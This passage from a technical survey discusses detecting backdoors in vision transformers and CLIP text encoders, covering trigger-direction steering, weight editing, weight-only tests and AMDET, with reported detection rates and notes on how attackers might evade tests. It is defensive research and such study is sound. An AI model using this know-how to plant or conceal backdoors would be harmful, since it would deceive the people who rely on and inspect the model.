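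BackdoorIDS can miss a backdoor in the classifier because it never runs the classifier. In the DetectViT paper, Huang and colleagues call embedding-based tests "blind" to such attacks. As with TrojViT, the trigger still has to change the embedding, but a small change can decide the label if the attacker has given it a large weight. The embedding would then drift as a clean image's does, with no jump when the masks cover the trigger. If the encoder is unmodified, BackdoorIDS gives the same result whether or not the classifier has a backdoor.

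Patch processing tracks the predicted label, which also depends on the classifier. In the DetectViT comparison, it caught 87.6% of TrojViT's triggered images, with a false positive rate of 21.44%. Another test could mask the image gradually, as BackdoorIDS does, but track the class scores instead of the embedding.

### Finding the trigger's direction

An inspector who knows the trigger can add it to clean images and compare the model's activations, the numbers that its tokens hold after each layer. Karayalçin and colleagues average the difference over *n* such pairs. If *a<sub>l</sub>*(*x*) stands for the activations after layer *l*, the trigger direction is

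$$r_l=\frac1n\sum_{(x,x')}\bigl(a_l(x')-a_l(x)\bigr)$$

This is a between-image shift, measured in activations instead of attention. One version uses only the CLS token and another uses all tokens.

Any consistent change to an image, such as a harmless watermark, produces such a direction. To test whether a direction controls the backdoor, Karayalçin and colleagues add it to the activations of images without the trigger and check whether the model returns the attacker's label. They also subtract it from the activations of triggered images and check whether the true label returns. They average the results over 33 ViT-Base models in which the attack originally succeeded at least 90% of the time.

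| Tokens changed | Clean images given the attacker's label after adding the direction (%) | Triggered images given their true label after subtracting it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLS only | 67.6 | 21.3 |
| All | 93.7 | 53.8 |

Without the subtraction, only 2.1% of the triggered images got their true label. The direction affects the backdoor, but subtracting it in a single layer often fails to undo the attack. One reason may be that the same average vector doesn't fit every image.

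Editing the weights works better. Let *r* be the direction, scaled to length 1. For each matrix *W* that writes to the tokens, Karayalçin and colleagues compute

$$W_{\text{new}}=W-r\,r^{\top}W$$

The edited matrix can no longer add to a token along *r*. For example, if *r* is (0, 1) and a layer would have added (3, 2) to a token, it now adds (3, 0). On average, the edit cut attack success from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 82.8% to 82.0%. The exception was an attack that blended a picture into CIFAR100 images, which still succeeded 53.9% of the time after the edit when 5% of the training images were poisoned.

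The edit changes the patch embedding and the output matrices of the attention layers and MLPs, but not the matrices that compute queries and keys. It can therefore disable a trigger that acts through the value vectors or the MLPs and might not appear in a map of attention weights. But an inspector can use the edit only if she knows the trigger.

### Where each kind of trigger appears

Repeating the steering test in every layer shows roughly where the model has combined the evidence for a trigger.

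For a fixed pattern, such as a square or a blended Hello Kitty picture, adding the all-token direction works even in the earliest layers, where the model has not yet combined the parts of the pattern in different patches. In a DeiT-S with a BadNets square, steering the CLS token alone works only in the last few layers.

The stealthier attacks WaNet, BPP (which reduces the number of colour levels) and SSBA (which adds a faint pattern computed for each image) reach the CLS token in earlier layers. In the DeiT-S with a WaNet backdoor, steering CLS starts to work around the middle of the network. With SSBA, it starts to work at about layer 5 or 6 in ViT-Base models trained on three different datasets. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that each token can detect these small disturbances by itself, whereas the model must recognise different parts of a fixed pattern in different places.

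The Hello Kitty picture covers the whole image, but in the early layers the model processes it more like a square than like a warp. The division is therefore not simply between patch triggers and distributed ones.

The late arrival of patch triggers may be a problem for plain rollout, which gives little weight to attention that begins in late layers. If tokens attend to a trigger only from layer 10 of 12 onward, that attention can add at most 0.2% of the map's heat to the trigger's patch, while an average patch gets about 0.5%. But steering doesn't measure attention, so someone would have to compare rollout with the last layer's map on these models to know whether this happens.

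The all-token direction could help with that comparison. It has a separate component for each patch, and an experimenter could plot the lengths of these components on the image grid. The plot would show where the trigger changes the activations, even where it does not change the attention weights.

### Searching the weights without any images

Karayalçin and colleagues also propose a test that needs neither images nor the trigger. A vision transformer's residual connections carry an early layer's output to the classifier. If an early layer has learned to recognise a stealthy trigger, its output weights may point directly towards the attacker's target class.

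For each class *i*, the test takes the classifier's weight vector *c<sub>i</sub>* and computes its products with the output weights of the first few layers, *c<sub>i</sub>*<sup>⊤</sup>*W*. The class's score *s<sub>i</sub>* depends on how many of these products exceed a threshold *t* in absolute value. (The formula in the paper counts them, while the text describes adding them up.) The test then measures how far the highest score stands out from the second highest:

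$$Z=\frac{s_{\text{top}}-s_{\text{second}}}{\max(\sigma,t)}$$

where *σ* is the standard deviation of all scores except the highest. A value above 3 suggests a backdoor and also identifies the attacker's class, which would tell an inspector which class to choose for gradient rollout.

The test detects WaNet and BPP easily, is often borderline on SSBA, and does not work at all for patch triggers. It therefore complements attention maps well, since they work best on large patches and are poor at finding warps. The test takes about a minute per model. However, the main results come from trying many combinations of thresholds and layers, and they include no false positive rate on clean models. An inspector who tried as many settings on a clean model might also find one with *Z* above 3. Karayalçin and colleagues add that an attacker who controls the training could avoid the test fairly easily.

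An inspector with some clean images can also look for the attacker's class by making tiny pixel changes that push each image towards any wrong label. In a CIFAR100 model with a BPP backdoor, 41% of the images ended up in the attacker's class, compared with about 1% if all 100 classes were equally likely. The pixel changes also moved the CLS token in much the same direction as the trigger does. But the attacker's class received only about 4% of the images for WaNet, where other classes had similar shares, and well under 1% for SSBA and the blended picture.

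### Searching a text encoder for an unknown trigger

An image's attention map can't reveal a backdoor in CLIP's text encoder. AMDET, presented in *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), searches text encoders for text triggers but does not search for image triggers.

In a clean CLIP text encoder, the tokens attend mostly to the marker at the start of the text. In a backdoored one, they attend to the trigger if it is present, and their final vectors become similar, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8. AMDET uses this pattern to look for a backdoor when the trigger is unknown. It inserts an artificial vector after the start marker in 4,000 ordinary prompts and adjusts it until the tokens' final vectors become similar. The artificial vector must also make the output differ from the output for the original prompt and from a trusted model's output given the same vector.

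Clean models can fail this test too. Wang and colleagues found vectors in OpenAI's official CLIP that made the encoder ignore the rest of the prompt, although nobody had planted a backdoor. An image generator that used the encoder drew nearly the same picture for every prompt. To filter out these natural backdoors, AMDET changes the vector slightly in two directions and measures how well it still works. The loss forms a smooth bowl around a planted backdoor but is irregular around a natural one.

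Wang and colleagues tested AMDET on 1,800 backdoored and 1,800 clean models that they had fine-tuned. Its average F1 score was 89.9%, and a search took five to six minutes. On CLIP with one of the two attack types, it found 91.67% of the backdoored models and, judging by its precision, also flagged about 13% of the clean ones. On SigLIP, a similar model, it flagged no clean models but missed about a fifth of the backdoored ones.

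If 10% of the CLIP checkpoints on a website had such a backdoor, only about 43% of the models AMDET flagged would be backdoored. A pass would be more informative because it would lower the probability of a backdoor from 10% to about 1%, but only for the kind of text trigger that AMDET looks for.

Wang and colleagues say AMDET needs no prior knowledge of the training data, the trigger or its target. It does need a trusted model from the same family, and without that comparison it found none of the backdoored models. Comparing the two models' weights would not show whether one has a backdoor, because ordinary fine-tuning also changes weights. AMDET is useful here because it tests what the changed weights do.

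For image encoders, the AMDET and BackdoorIDS papers both cite DECREE, which reconstructs a possible trigger by optimising an image pattern. An unusually small pattern suggests a backdoor. A defender could then paste that pattern onto clean images and run the tests that require a known trigger, including comparing the attention maps before and after it is added.
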